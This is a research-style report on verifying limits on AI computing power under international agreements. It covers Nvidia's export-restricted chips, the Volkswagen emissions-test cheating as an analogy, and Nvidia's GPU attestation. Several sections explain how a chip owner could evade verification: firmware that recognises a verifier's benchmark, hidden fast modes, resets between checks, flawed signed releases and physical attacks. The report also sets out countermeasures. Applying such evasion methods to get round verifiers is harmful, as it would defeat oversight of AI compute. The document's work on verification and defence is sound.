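Nvidia has also sold slower versions of its data-centre chips to satisfy US export controls. The October 2022 rule applied to chips that exceeded both 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to other chips, according to the Commerce Department briefing *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022). Lowering either figure was enough to avoid the rule, and Nvidia lowered the bandwidth. The A800, its version of the A100 for Chinese customers, had 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, according to a Chinese distributor's specification reported by eeNews Europe.

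The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the higher bandwidth, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). A firmware limit that the buyer could reprogram would therefore not have exempted the A800. Nvidia's spokesperson used similar wording, telling Reuters that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it" (Euronews, 2022).

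It is unclear from the statement which kind of limit the A800 had. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* attributes the assurance to the chip's hardware, which suggests fuses, but "hardware" is the outlet's paraphrase, not part of the quotation. HotHardware guessed at an "LHR-like" lock in *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. Signed firmware that only Nvidia could replace would also have stopped customers from reprogramming the chip. Nvidia also reduced the networking capabilities of the H800, the equivalent version of the H100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia readies cut-down HGX H20 GPU for China*, but how it did so does not appear to be public.

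In October 2023 the Biden administration moved to stop these sales (Fortune, 2023), with new thresholds that covered both chips. Nvidia replaced them with the H20, which it also made from H100 silicon. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores* that a tested H20 had 41 per cent fewer processing cores than the largest H100 configuration. Nvidia probably left the missing cores on the chip and disabled them with fuses, the usual way to sell one design at several speeds, but neither point seems to have been publicly confirmed.

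The RTX 6000D, a later card for China, has a memory limit that is visible on the board. It is a reduced version of the RTX Pro 6000, and Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips* reports that four memory chips are missing. At 3 gigabytes each, they account for the drop from 96 to 84 gigabytes. An inspector could check this by opening the card and counting the chips, without trusting Nvidia or running any software. The card also has fewer active cores, which an inspector could not count this way.

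### What an agreement could take from the case

The mining cards belonged to private owners around the world, and nobody inspected them. Miners had no reason to hide their activity, and NiceHash could advertise its success in bypassing the limiter. Under an agreement, inspectors could visit a data centre, ask which firmware the chips were running and request evidence, such as the signed firmware report that Nvidia's GPU attestation provides. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that verification hardware should aim to be tamper-evident but need not be impossible to defeat, and rates physical inspection as possible today. By that standard, a limiter that a determined owner could break might still be useful if breaking it left a trace that inspectors would find.

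A state could also spend more than a mining company on defeating the limiter, and it would keep a successful workaround secret, so the verifier could not rely on the technology press to report it. Until the verifier has good evidence of which firmware a chip is running, the cautious course is to count the chip at the full speed of its hardware.

Nvidia wanted its limit to hold, but an ordinary release error undid it on the first cards. A designer on the prover's side could sign a release without the limit and call it an accident, and the verifier would have trouble proving otherwise. Petrie warns that chips can keep using a single flawed signed release indefinitely unless a later update raises the minimum version they accept. He proposes firmware that stops an AI chip when its licence from a regulator runs out. He suggests that several regulators might have to sign each licence, and an agreement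 could also require joint signatures on firmware. Without them, the maker could end a limit whenever it chose, as Nvidia did in October 2022.

Firmware limits have an advantage over fuses because they can be added to chips already in use. Nvidia could not impose its limiter on cards it had already sold, because their owners could keep the old drivers. Governments, however, could require the update and have inspectors confirm that each chip cannot run older versions. Petrie estimated in 2024 that existing chips with common security features, probably including Nvidia's H100, could support licensing firmware within a year, but he acknowledges that it would remain vulnerable to physical attacks.

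His design would also be simpler than the mining limiter in one respect, because it counts clock cycles and does not need to identify what the chip is doing. Nvidia's software had to detect one algorithm, and PC Gamer notes that miners could still mine some other cryptocurrencies at full speed. An agreement that slowed only AI training would also require telling programs apart, and those programs would be far more varied. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a July 2026 paper, argues for chips that run AI at full speed and slow down only when necessary, but it reports that most enforcement mechanisms are still policy proposals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls for more research on how owners could get around throttling on current chips.

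A prover could also use this kind of recognition to deceive the verifier. A driver that can detect Ethereum mining and halve the card's speed could as easily detect a verifier's benchmark and slow the card while it runs, much as Volkswagen's diesel software recognised emissions tests.

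## Volkswagen's diesel software, which recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are probably the best-documented case of equipment that behaved differently when officials were testing it. From model year 2009, the company sold cars in the United States with software that could tell an emissions test from ordinary driving. During a test, the cars kept emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to ozone and fine-particle pollution, under the legal limit. On the road, the software weakened the pollution controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

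A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a new model in the United States. For the main emissions test, the car's wheels turn on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a published schedule that sets the speed for each second of a 31-minute cycle. A fixed schedule lets laboratories compare results and tells carmakers what they have to meet, but it also gave Volkswagen's engineers a pattern to look for. Their software recognised the published cycles, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the criminal case, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which barely moves when a car is on rollers.

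### The road study

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, commissioned the study that led to the discovery of the software. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had found that diesel cars in Europe emitted, on average, four to seven times the NOx limit on the researchers' road routes. The ICCT asked West Virginia University to make similar measurements in the United States. The award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

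Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported on three vehicles without naming their makes. West Virginia University later confirmed that the two with high emissions were Volkswagens (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015), and a staff memo for a congressional hearing identified them as a 2012 Jetta and a 2013 Passat (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Allegations*, 2015). Both had the same 2.0-litre engine, but the Jetta caught NOx in a trap and the Passat treated its exhaust with a urea solution. The third vehicle was a heavier four-wheel-drive model from another maker that also used urea. The team rented two of the vehicles and got the Passat from a private owner.

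The engineers fitted each vehicle with a portable system that measures exhaust emissions as the car drives. They drove set routes on a Los Angeles motorway, on city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and up and down a mountain road that climbs about 1,000 metres. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-quality regulator, also tested the two Volkswagens on the rollers in its certification laboratory. The table gives average NOx emissions in grams per kilometre.

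| Test | Jetta | Passat | Third vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal limit | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Laboratory, standard cycle | 0.022 | 0.016 | not tested |
| Motorway, Los Angeles | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| City streets, Los Angeles | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Mountain road | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| City streets, San Diego | 1.480 | 0.675 | not driven |
| City streets, San Francisco | not driven | 0.815 | 0.053 |

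Thompson and colleagues put the Jetta's road emissions at 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat's at 5 to 20 times. Over a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle, the Passat averaged six times the limit, though its emissions sometimes stayed below the limit on flat stretches with the cruise control on.

Neither the roads nor the equipment could explain the Volkswagens' results. Some excess emissions on the road were expected, because the instruments and two people added about 300 kilograms to each car and the standard cycle has no hills. But the third vehicle carried a heavier load on the same kinds of road and stayed close to the limit except on the mountain. The engineers had also scanned all three vehicles for fault codes and found none.

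The engineers did not accuse anyone of cheating. They took the good laboratory results as further evidence that the two cars were working as intended, and suggested ordinary explanations for the Passat's emissions, such as an undersized catalyst or sparing use of the urea solution. They also warned against drawing general conclusions from only three vehicles. They had found a large gap between two measurements of the same car, but could not tell from the measurements alone whether poor engineering or deceit had caused it.

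### Sixteen months to an admission

The study came out in May 2014, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. In between, the company told the EPA and CARB that the excess emissions could come from "various technical issues and unexpected in-use conditions". At a U.S. House hearing in October 2015, Christopher Grundler, who ran the EPA's vehicle emissions office, said California had heard several plausible explanations, some chemical and some physical.

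In December 2014, Volkswagen recalled about 500,000 cars to install new software that it said would fix the problem. CARB let the recall go ahead but began testing the repaired cars itself in May 2015. It tested them in the laboratory and on the road, found little improvement, and shared the results with the company in July. During the technical meetings that followed, Volkswagen disclosed that the cars had a second calibration, meant to run only during official tests.

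The regulators then used their strongest leverage, telling Volkswagen in August that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models until it explained the emissions. On 3 September, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed what amounted to a defeat device, the legal term for a feature that weakens emission controls in normal use. The EPA's notice of violation, issued on 18 September, covered roughly 482,000 four-cylinder cars (CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). A second notice in November covered larger 3.0-litre engines, and the total reached about 590,000 US cars from model years 2009 to 2016 (EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). At the hearing, the head of Volkswagen's American business agreed that the worldwide figure was about 11 million cars.

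In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. According to the Justice Department, its engineers turned to the software when they realised they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the American emissions limit and attract enough buyers. In 2014, they improved the software's ability to recognise a test and put the new version into cars already on the road. The company told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions.

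More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have uncovered the cheating. Every affected car had the software, so if a regulator had run the standard cycle on a thousand of them, all would have passed.

### On-road testing and its margins

A US rule on defeat devices, in force by 2011, already let the EPA test cars using any driving cycles and conditions they might reasonably meet in normal use (Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices*, 2011). A week after the notice of violation, the EPA's compliance director sent manufacturers a letter telling them to expect such tests in addition to the standard ones (Bunker, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, 2015). The letter did not describe the tests, so manufacturers could no longer prepare for a known set of them. CARB also announced enhanced testing of diesel cars, and the 2017 settlement required Volkswagen to test its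 own cars on the road with portable instruments.

The European Union went further and made a road test, called Real Driving Emissions, part of the approval of new car models. The Commission had been working on stricter testing since 2007, according to its Joint Research Centre, and adopted the procedure in May 2015, four months before the EPA's notice. It set the permitted margins that October, according to *Real Driving Emissions*, a history of the rules by the industry association AECC.

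The margin is set by a "conformity factor", the maximum multiple of the laboratory limit that a car may emit on the road. For diesel cars that limit was 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. ICCT (2016) gives the factor as 2.1 for new models by September 2017, falling to 1.5 by January 2020. The European Commission later lowered the final factor to 1.43.

| Conformity factor | Permitted on the road (mg/km) | Status |
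|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 168 | Temporary, from 2017 |
| 1.5 | 120 | Original final value |
| 1.43 | 114 | Revised final value |
| 1.23 | 98 | Judged achievable in a later review |

The final factor allows for the measurement uncertainty of portable instruments. The Joint Research Centre reviewed more than 550 tests and concluded that this allowance could fall from 43 to 23 per cent with current equipment, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility*. The Commission said it aimed to remove the allowance altogether. The temporary factor of 2.1 was more contentious because it let new cars emit more than twice the laboratory limit. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in court. After a judgment in December 2018, the Commission proposed writing the factors into the main emissions law.

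The Volkswagens in the American study would have failed under even the loosest margin. Their lowest average on any set route was 344 milligrams per kilometre, more than twice the 168 that Europe first allowed. But a car that exceeded the limit by a third would have passed under any of the first three factors in the table.

Since January 2019, European authorities have also had to run yearly checks on cars already in circulation, and independent parties can run officially recognised tests through accredited laboratories (*Clean Mobility*, a Commission question-and-answer document). The road procedure seems to have worked. The Joint Research Centre reports that cars approved under it emit substantially less NOx than earlier ones, and DieselNet's *EU*, a technical guide to the rules, says the test forced makers to install more robust exhaust treatment.

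### How far the analogy with chips goes

The Volkswagen case is only an analogy for AI chips, because there appears to be no public evidence of a data-centre chip that recognises a verifier's benchmark. But a standard benchmark is at least as predictable as a driving cycle, and the software behind Nvidia's mining limiter already recognised one type of program. A benchmark result therefore shows only how the chip behaves during the benchmark.

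A party to a cap on computing power would want its chips to score low on a test, and a low score is much easier to produce than clean exhaust. Volkswagen's pollution controls had to work properly throughout the test, and its engineers came to suspect that the strain was causing hardware failures. A chip would only have to run slowly, which any chip can do without straining its hardware.

The owner of a data centre may not need special software to cheat. Volkswagen had to build its cheat into the car's software because regulators ran some of the tests themselves. An owner who runs the benchmark can lower the chips' power limit beforehand or use a badly written program, even if the firmware is genuine. The verifier would at least have to supply the program and control the settings, and the firmware might still recognise the program.

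Access is also harder. The West Virginia team could rent a Volkswagen like any other customer, and the company had no say in which car the team got or where they drove it. A verifier could buy an Nvidia chip on the open market, but that chip would not contain firmware that a particular owner had installed later. A state's domestically made chips might not be for sale. The verifier would need the right to choose chips from the racks, at times the owner could not predict.

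The nearest equivalent to driving on the road is the owner's real work. A company training a model wants the run to finish quickly, so it has little reason to slow its chips down during training. If a verifier saw the chips complete real work faster than their declared peak, it would know the declaration was false, but failing to see this would prove much less. Suppose a chip's true peak is 1.4 times the declared one, and training reaches half of the true peak, the typical figure in the RAND paper. The chip would then run at 70 per cent of its declared peak, which could pass for a well-tuned program on a correctly declared chip. A chip whose true peak was twice the declared one would appear to run at 100 per cent, which should make any verifier suspicious.

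Surprise checks would help if the owner used a hidden fast mode only some of the time. If the chips were in that mode for 5 per cent of hours, 59 checks at random moments would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it (1 − 0.95^59). This assumes that the owner cannot leave the fast mode when a check begins. An inspector's arrival at the gate would give enough warning to do so, since a chip can change its clock speed in a fraction of a second. The road study avoided this problem because its portable instruments sampled exhaust that had already left the engine, and the car's software could not detect them. Sensors outside the chip might similarly let a verifier take measurements without the chip's software detecting them.

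A verifier who finds a discrepancy should expect a long argument about it. The owner of a data centre could blame heat, power limits or a driver version, and any of these might be the true cause. Volkswagen kept offering explanations until regulators refused to approve its next models for sale. An agreement between states provides no similar leverage unless the parties create it, for example by counting chips at the highest speed consistent with the evidence until the owner accounts for the difference. The verifier should also test again after every firmware update, including any the owner offers as a fix.

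## Nvidia's GPU attestation, a signed report of firmware

To retest a chip after each firmware update, a verifier must know when the firmware has changed. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip Nvidia makes) can help from the H100 generation onwards, because they can produce a signed report of the firmware they loaded at startup.

Nvidia built GPU attestation for confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. For example, a hospital that rents chips from a cloud company may want to keep patients' records from the company's staff, so the chip and the host computer's processor encrypt the data that passes between them. The hospital checks the chip's attestation before sending anything. The hospital is the verifier, and it trusts Nvidia but not the cloud company. Under an international agreement, the verifier would have no data to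 protect. It would want to know what another state's chips can do, and it might not trust Nvidia.

### How a chip produces its report

Nvidia publishes only high-level descriptions of the attestation process. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out many of the steps by recording the messages between an H100 and its driver and comparing them with Nvidia's patents and papers.

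Attestation depends on a private identity key, different for each H100, that Nvidia burns into the chip's fuses. Nvidia keeps the matching public key and uses it to issue a certificate that the chip is genuine. According to Gu and colleagues, only one security processor inside the chip can read the private key.

When the chip starts, several small processors inside it load their firmware in a fixed order. Read-only code in the chip checks Nvidia's signature on the first processor's firmware, and on some boards a separate security controller also checks it. The first processor then checks the firmware of the next, which manages the whole chip, and the sequence continues from there. Firmware altered by an outsider should fail these checks and never run. Some of the firmware comes with the driver, and the host computer reloads it at each start, so Nvidia can change it through an ordinary driver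 release.

The chip also measures what it loads. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes. The H100 has room for 64 measurements, and its hardware lets later code add to a measurement but not overwrite it. Nvidia's engineers found it impractical to measure every setting and all of the chip's memory, so the chip measures the firmware and a selection of important settings.

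The chip derives a second key, the attestation key, from the secret in its fuses and some of these firmware measurements. It signs its reports with the attestation key. A chip that started with different firmware should derive a different key.

To request a report, the verifier sends the chip a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip returns a signed report that contains the nonce, so the verifier knows that the report is new. The verifier then checks that the attestation key, which signed the report, belongs to a genuine chip by following a chain of five certificates from that key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own stored copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also asks an online Nvidia service whether any certificate in the chain has been withdrawn.

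The report identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU's circuit board. The verifier uses these versions to download the matching reference files from Nvidia, which creates, signs and hosts them for each release. It then compares the chip's measurements with the values in the files, and the chip fails if any measurement doesn't match.

Customers can run these checks with software that Nvidia publishes, or they can send the report to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed list of results called a token. Intel offers a combined check of an Intel processor and up to eight Nvidia GPUs (Intel, 2026). Intel can verify the GPUs without sending the reports to Nvidia's service, but it still relies on Nvidia for the reference files and the certificates' status.

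### The claims in the token

Nvidia calls each entry in the token a claim. The table lists the main claims, with values from a sample token that Intel published for a Blackwell GPU, the generation after the H100 and H200.

| Claim | Meaning | Value in Intel's sample |
|---|---|---|
| hwmodel | Hardware model | GB100 |
| ueid | Identity number of the individual chip | A 48-digit number |
| secboot | Whether secure boot is on | true |
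| dbgstat | Whether debugging facilities are on | disabled |
| measres | Whether the measurements match the reference values | success |
| Driver version | Release of the driver | 590.48.01 |
| VBIOS version | Release of the firmware on the board | 97.00.D9.00.35 |
| Certificate status | Whether the chip's certificates are valid | valid |

The debug state matters because Nvidia offers a developer mode that relaxes the chip's protections so programmers can study how their code runs. A verifier should not rely on a chip in that mode.

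Most of the other claims in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* record whether individual steps of the check succeeded, such as whether the nonce matched and whether the verifier could download the reference files. The list has no claim for the chip's speed, clock, power limit or number of working arithmetic units.

The hardware model in a token may not identify the exact product. "GB100" appears to be Nvidia's name for a chip design, while customers buy products such as the B200. Nvidia has sold different products based on the same design, such as the H100 and the slower H20 for China. If the token gives only the design, an H100 and an H20 would report the same model. The verifier would then need the VBIOS version, or Nvidia's records for the chip's identity number, to tell them apart.

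### What a passing report establishes

If Nvidia is honest and its keys are secure, a passing report shows that a genuine Nvidia chip answered the request and that the firmware it had loaded by then matched an Nvidia release. The report doesn't show where the chip is, and proposals to locate chips from the timing of signed replies need additional measurements.

Nvidia's attestation report doesn't include the chip's speed. The chip's clock settings might be among the measurements, but no public source confirms this. Nvidia's documentation lists "Static HW Configurations" and "Runtime / Dynamic States" among the things measured, but doesn't list the settings in either category. The reference files identify measurements only by number, and Nvidia does not appear to have published a key to the numbers.

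There are two reasons to doubt that the measurements cover ordinary clock and power settings. First, checking a setting against reference values works only if the setting has one or a few correct values, but customers can legitimately choose from a range of power limits. Second, Nvidia may have no security reason to include these settings. For its network cards, NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest* limits the reference values to measurements that affect the device's security, and lowering the power limit normally doesn't affect security.

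A verifier might still be able to infer a chip's speed limit from the report. If the attested firmware fixes the chip's highest clock speed, the verifier could calculate the peak rate from it. Nvidia would have to disclose the maximum clock speed that each firmware release allows, and the verifier would have to trust that figure. For an H200, a release that allowed clocks 10 per cent above the advertised speed would raise the TPP from 15,832 to about 17,415. That release and one limited to the advertised speed could both pass attestation, since Nvidia would have signed both.

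Confidential mode can slow the connection between the chip and its host processor, a property that an agreement might limit. When Nvidia introduced the mode, it measured only about 4 gigabytes per second between the host and an H100, because the host had to encrypt the data. The ordinary connection on an H200 is rated at 128 gigabytes per second. The mode does not slow the chip's arithmetic or its memory. Nvidia also switches off the chip's performance counters in this mode, because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing, so a verifier could not use them to count operations.

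The GPU's report also leaves out the kernel driver, the part of the driver that runs inside the host's operating system. A user on Nvidia's developer forum found that the check still passed after he modified this driver. A reply in the thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, explained that the GPU measures the firmware the driver loads but not the driver itself. Because the driver handles the encryption keys, a confidential-computing customer needs a second report, from the host processor, to check that the driver is genuine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes using both reports as standard for Blackwell GPUs.

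An unmeasured driver would matter less to a verifier enforcing a speed limit, because the verifier can assume that the chip runs at the highest clock speed its firmware allows.

How fast GPUs exchange data depends partly on network cards and switches, and NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes separate attestation for several of these devices. A passing report from every GPU in a building would therefore not establish how fast the GPUs can work together.

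### The evaluation on Google Cloud

CENSUS, a security company in Athens, tested attestation on an early-access Google Cloud machine with an H100 and an Intel processor. Its paper *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) reports that the main checks worked as expected on both chips. Intel's combined check did not yet work on Google Cloud, so the team linked the two reports itself. It put a fingerprint of the server's security certificate into the Intel processor's signed report, then requested the GPU's report over a connection that used the same certificate. This gave the customer evidence that it was dealing with the same machine throughout.

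CENSUS's criticisms mostly concern how much customers have to trust the vendors. Google lets customers check the fingerprint of the firmware that starts its virtual machines, which confirms that the firmware is Google's. It does not publish the source code, however, so customers cannot find out what the firmware does. CENSUS also concluded that Intel could re-sign an altered processor report without breaking the certificate chain. It considered this unlikely, but customers have no technical protection against it.

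The evaluation team also found a bug in Intel's attestation service, which Intel had not introduced maliciously. The team advised customers to compare each token with the original report, because customers who don't are trusting the service instead of the hardware.

CENSUS had more success with the Intel program that signs the processor's reports. Intel publishes the program's source code and build instructions, and the team rebuilt it and got the same fingerprint that Intel had published. Intel did not offer the same for another important component, the module that isolates virtual machines, so the team had to take that module's fingerprint on trust. Most of Nvidia's GPU firmware is closed in the same way, according to Gu and colleagues.

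The evaluation covered one type of machine and a cooperative cloud provider. It is good evidence that attestation works when all parties cooperate, but weaker evidence that it works when an owner is trying to mislead the verifier.

### Modified firmware when the verifier trusts Nvidia

Signature checks at start-up should stop an operator from running altered firmware. If the altered firmware ran anyway, its fingerprint should not match Nvidia's reference value. The operator would therefore have to defeat the chip's security rather than just replace a file.

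Old Nvidia releases are harder to deal with. The verifier downloads the reference file for whichever version the chip reports, so a match shows that the firmware is a genuine release, but not that the agreement allows it. For example, the driver that Nvidia accidentally released in 2021 without its full mining limiter was a genuine release. The verifier therefore needs to check the version claims in the token against its own list of accepted versions. Nvidia can also withdraw the certificates of flawed releases, and it has built firmware revocation into its chips since before the H100.

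The verifier can keep that list up to date because Nvidia's reference files are public. *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, a wiki page of the internet standards body IETF, explains how anyone can list and download the files from Nvidia's server. An agreement could require Nvidia to give notice before adding a release.

The operator could also switch off confidential mode or leave some chips out of the check. Neither would produce a false report, so the verifier would have to treat a missing report as a violation. It would also need an independent count of the chips, since attestation covers only the chips that are checked.

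### Modified firmware when the verifier distrusts the maker

If China checks Nvidia's chips, or the United States checks Huawei's, the maker is on the prover's side and controls everything the check relies on. The RAND paper reports that Huawei has also built or announced a version of confidential computing.

Firmware with a hidden faster mode would pass attestation, because Nvidia both signs the firmware and publishes the fingerprints it is checked against. Nvidia says it keeps only the public half of each chip's identity key, but Beijing could not rule out that a copy of the private half exists, which would let its holder sign false reports. Nvidia also runs the service that reports which certificates are still valid, so it could make genuine chips fail. To provide the reference files, Nvidia collects the requester's IP address and the GPU's unique identity, and a government might not want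 a foreign company to have a record of which chips it checked and when.

Baker and colleagues also note that firmware takes part in producing its own measurements, so malicious firmware might report the fingerprint of a legitimate version. Attestation should still catch less sophisticated tampering. To catch the rest, they suggest taking some chips apart and scanning the memory that holds the firmware. Inspectors might only need to examine the code that runs first, because that code checks everything loaded after it. Comparing the rest of the silicon with its design would take more work.

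If the two states created the reference measurements jointly, as the RAND paper proposes, the verifier would not have to rely on the maker for the fingerprint. But both states could correctly record the fingerprint of firmware with a hidden mode, so someone the verifier trusts would also have to examine the code. Baker and colleagues list several ways to do this, including publishing the design, confidential disclosure, attempts by outside experts to break it, and mathematical proof that a small program does only what it should.

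A maker that can still sign updates could replace the agreed firmware at any time. Baker and colleagues therefore want the maker's signing key to be revocable, which they note is a common feature of cryptographic systems, and suggest that the verifier could take over the authority to approve firmware. Operators might object, because a rival government with that authority could block an urgent security repair. Requiring both states to approve updates would reduce the risk of a secret change, but either state could still delay a repair.

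Replacing the signing key does not change the identity keys inside the chips. Baker and colleagues treat generating these keys securely as a separate challenge when neither the designer nor the manufacturer is trusted. No vendor's documentation offers a solution, because ordinary customers have to trust the maker to generate the keys securely.

### Keeping the approved firmware in place

An attestation describes the chip at the time of the request, though Nvidia's should remain accurate for some time afterwards. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a company white paper, states that once the firmware has loaded, the hardware prevents anyone from modifying it until the chip is reset. An owner who wanted to run different firmware would therefore have to reset the chip, load that firmware, do the work, and reset the chip again before the next check.

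Baker and colleagues describe four main ways to detect or prevent this.

An update could make secure boot impossible to turn off, so the chip would accept only approved firmware at every start. This would need no new hardware, but vendors have reportedly tried it before and left exploitable flaws.

With suitable hardware, a chip could keep a counter that advances with every clock cycle spent without approved firmware and never decreases. The verifier would only need to read it occasionally, because the count would include every such cycle since the last reading.

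The verifier could request attestations at random times and require quick answers. If each chip receives a request every τ hours on average, and n chips run other firmware for T hours, the chance that at least one of them receives a request in that time is

P = 1 − e^(−nT/τ)

If each chip receives random requests averaging one every eight hours, a chip that ran other firmware for a day would have a 95 per cent chance of receiving one during that time. For a single hour, the chance would be 12 per cent, but if a hundred chips ran other firmware for that hour, the chance that at least one received a request would be over 99.9 per cent. Random requests are therefore much more likely to catch a large training run, which is what most proposed agreements are concerned with, than a brief violation on a single chip. The calculation assumes that a chip cannot restart with approved firmware before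 the answer is due. It also assumes a live connection to the chips, which Baker and colleagues note may be incompatible with keeping a secure site off outside networks.

Sensors outside the chip, such as electricity meters, could show whether it had been running continuously, because a reset would interrupt its work and might visibly change its power use. Unlike the other methods, this does not rely on the chip's own reports. However, owners also reset chips for maintenance, and the verifier would have to distinguish those resets from suspicious ones.

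Baker and colleagues also suggest that the verifier could send the chip a password when it starts and ask for it back later. If the chip keeps the password only in memory that loses its contents without power, a correct answer is evidence that the chip has stayed on. Nvidia's confidential mode already works similarly, since the chip destroys its encryption keys at every reset.

### Owners with physical access

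In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers undermined attestation reports from several vendors' confidential-computing hardware. Nvidia says its feature is not meant to withstand the most determined attacks of this type. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "basic physical attacks", such as eavesdropping on the connections between components, among the threats it covers and "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope.

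This is a reasonable boundary for a cloud service. A large cloud company would risk its business by attacking its customers' data, and it has many employees who might report it. Gu and colleagues add that opening a modern chip package is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. But an agreement has to deal with a state that owns its chips, can spend years studying them and can accept destroying some. The vendors therefore exclude the case that matters most to a treaty verifier.

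Baker and colleagues, like Ansari, settle for tamper-evident hardware and would have inspectors examine randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering. Cameras could watch the rest. The verifier would then rely on attestation between visits, and on inspectors to establish that nobody had opened the machines.

### Open roots of trust

A verifier would need to trust the maker less if both sides could read the design of the root of trust. Two projects publish such designs. Google and the non-profit engineering company lowRISC started OpenTitan in 2019, which covers the hardware and firmware of a security chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra in 2022. It is a smaller block within a larger processor that measures the first firmware to load and signs reports about it.

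With an open design, experts from both states could look for flaws and hidden functions, and each side could build the firmware itself and calculate its fingerprint, as CENSUS did with Intel's signing program. Baker and colleagues also expect that a part of the chip devoted only to security would be simpler to protect. They identify Nvidia's reliance on a broader-purpose processor as a weakness, and several experts they interviewed recommended a dedicated part. They also report that chip companies rarely hire leading outside laboratories to try to break their products.

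Publishing the design does not prove that a particular chip contains it. Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy, present on the chip but not in control of it. A verifier would have to examine sample chips to confirm that the published block controls which firmware runs. Publishing the design also does not determine who generates the secret keys or who approves updates.

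A separate chip would be easier to inspect than a block inside a large processor. Ansari describes a proposal called FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantees"), in which an additional processor monitors everything entering or leaving the AI chip, and a tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. Its designers recommend basing that processor on OpenTitan or Caliptra. Ansari notes that one enclosure is easier to protect than many small security blocks spread across a chip, but also creates a single point of failure. Nobody has yet published how much the monitoring would slow the AI chip.

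*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2018, gives general guidance on firmware. It recommends that a device accept only authenticated updates (protection), detect when its firmware has been corrupted (detection), and be able to restore a good version (recovery). Secure boot and attestation cover much of this guidance.

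The guidance gives two states a neutral list of functions to require from any maker's chips, but NIST wrote it to help owners protect their computers from attackers. Under an agreement, the owner may be the one who wants to change the firmware, and the authorised source of updates may be on the owner's side. The parties would have to add rules on who may authorise an update and who receives the evidence when a check fails.

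### How long better features would take

Firmware is the quickest part to change, taking one to two months according to informal industry estimates from 2026. Adding a small controller to the circuit board could take a few months, but larger changes, such as rearranging the memory, depend on scarce components. Changing the silicon takes more than two years, so a new security feature that Nvidia began designing in 2026 could appear at the earliest in its Feynman generation, which it expects to release in 2028.

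When chips with on-chip governance features are first released, data centres will still be full of older chips. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that the features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. If work began at the end of 2026, they would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari worries that by then chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated in the few companies whose cooperation makes such features practical.

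The estimates are for different things, so they do not conflict. A firmware update can reach most chips quickly, but it relies on the root of trust already built into them, including any flaws in it. New silicon can correct those flaws, but only in future chips. An agreement that came into force in the next few years would have to accept the existing hardware or pay to replace it.

Nvidia GPUs have checked firmware signatures since the V100, but Nvidia introduced the on-chip root of trust and measured start-up only with the H100. To learn what an older chip is running, a verifier would need a method that does not depend on a secret key inside the chip.

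## SAGE and other timed challenges sent to a GPU

A verifier can also look for altered software by timing a device, a method called software-based attestation, which doesn't rely on a secret key inside the device. The verifier sends the device an unpredictable random number. The device must use the number in a calculation that reads its own program, and return the result before a deadline. If someone has changed the program, the result will be wrong unless extra code covers up the change, and running that code takes time.

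Computer scientists first developed the method for ordinary processors. An early system called SWATT reads a device's memory in a pseudo-random order, so malicious code has to inspect every read in case it lands on altered memory. SWATT covers the whole memory, which takes too long on large machines. Pioneer, built for Intel's Pentium 4, checks only a small program, which then sets up a protected environment for other code. According to *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025), Armknecht and colleagues later worked out conditions under which such schemes are provably secure, including strict time limits and memory whose contents an attacker cannot compress.

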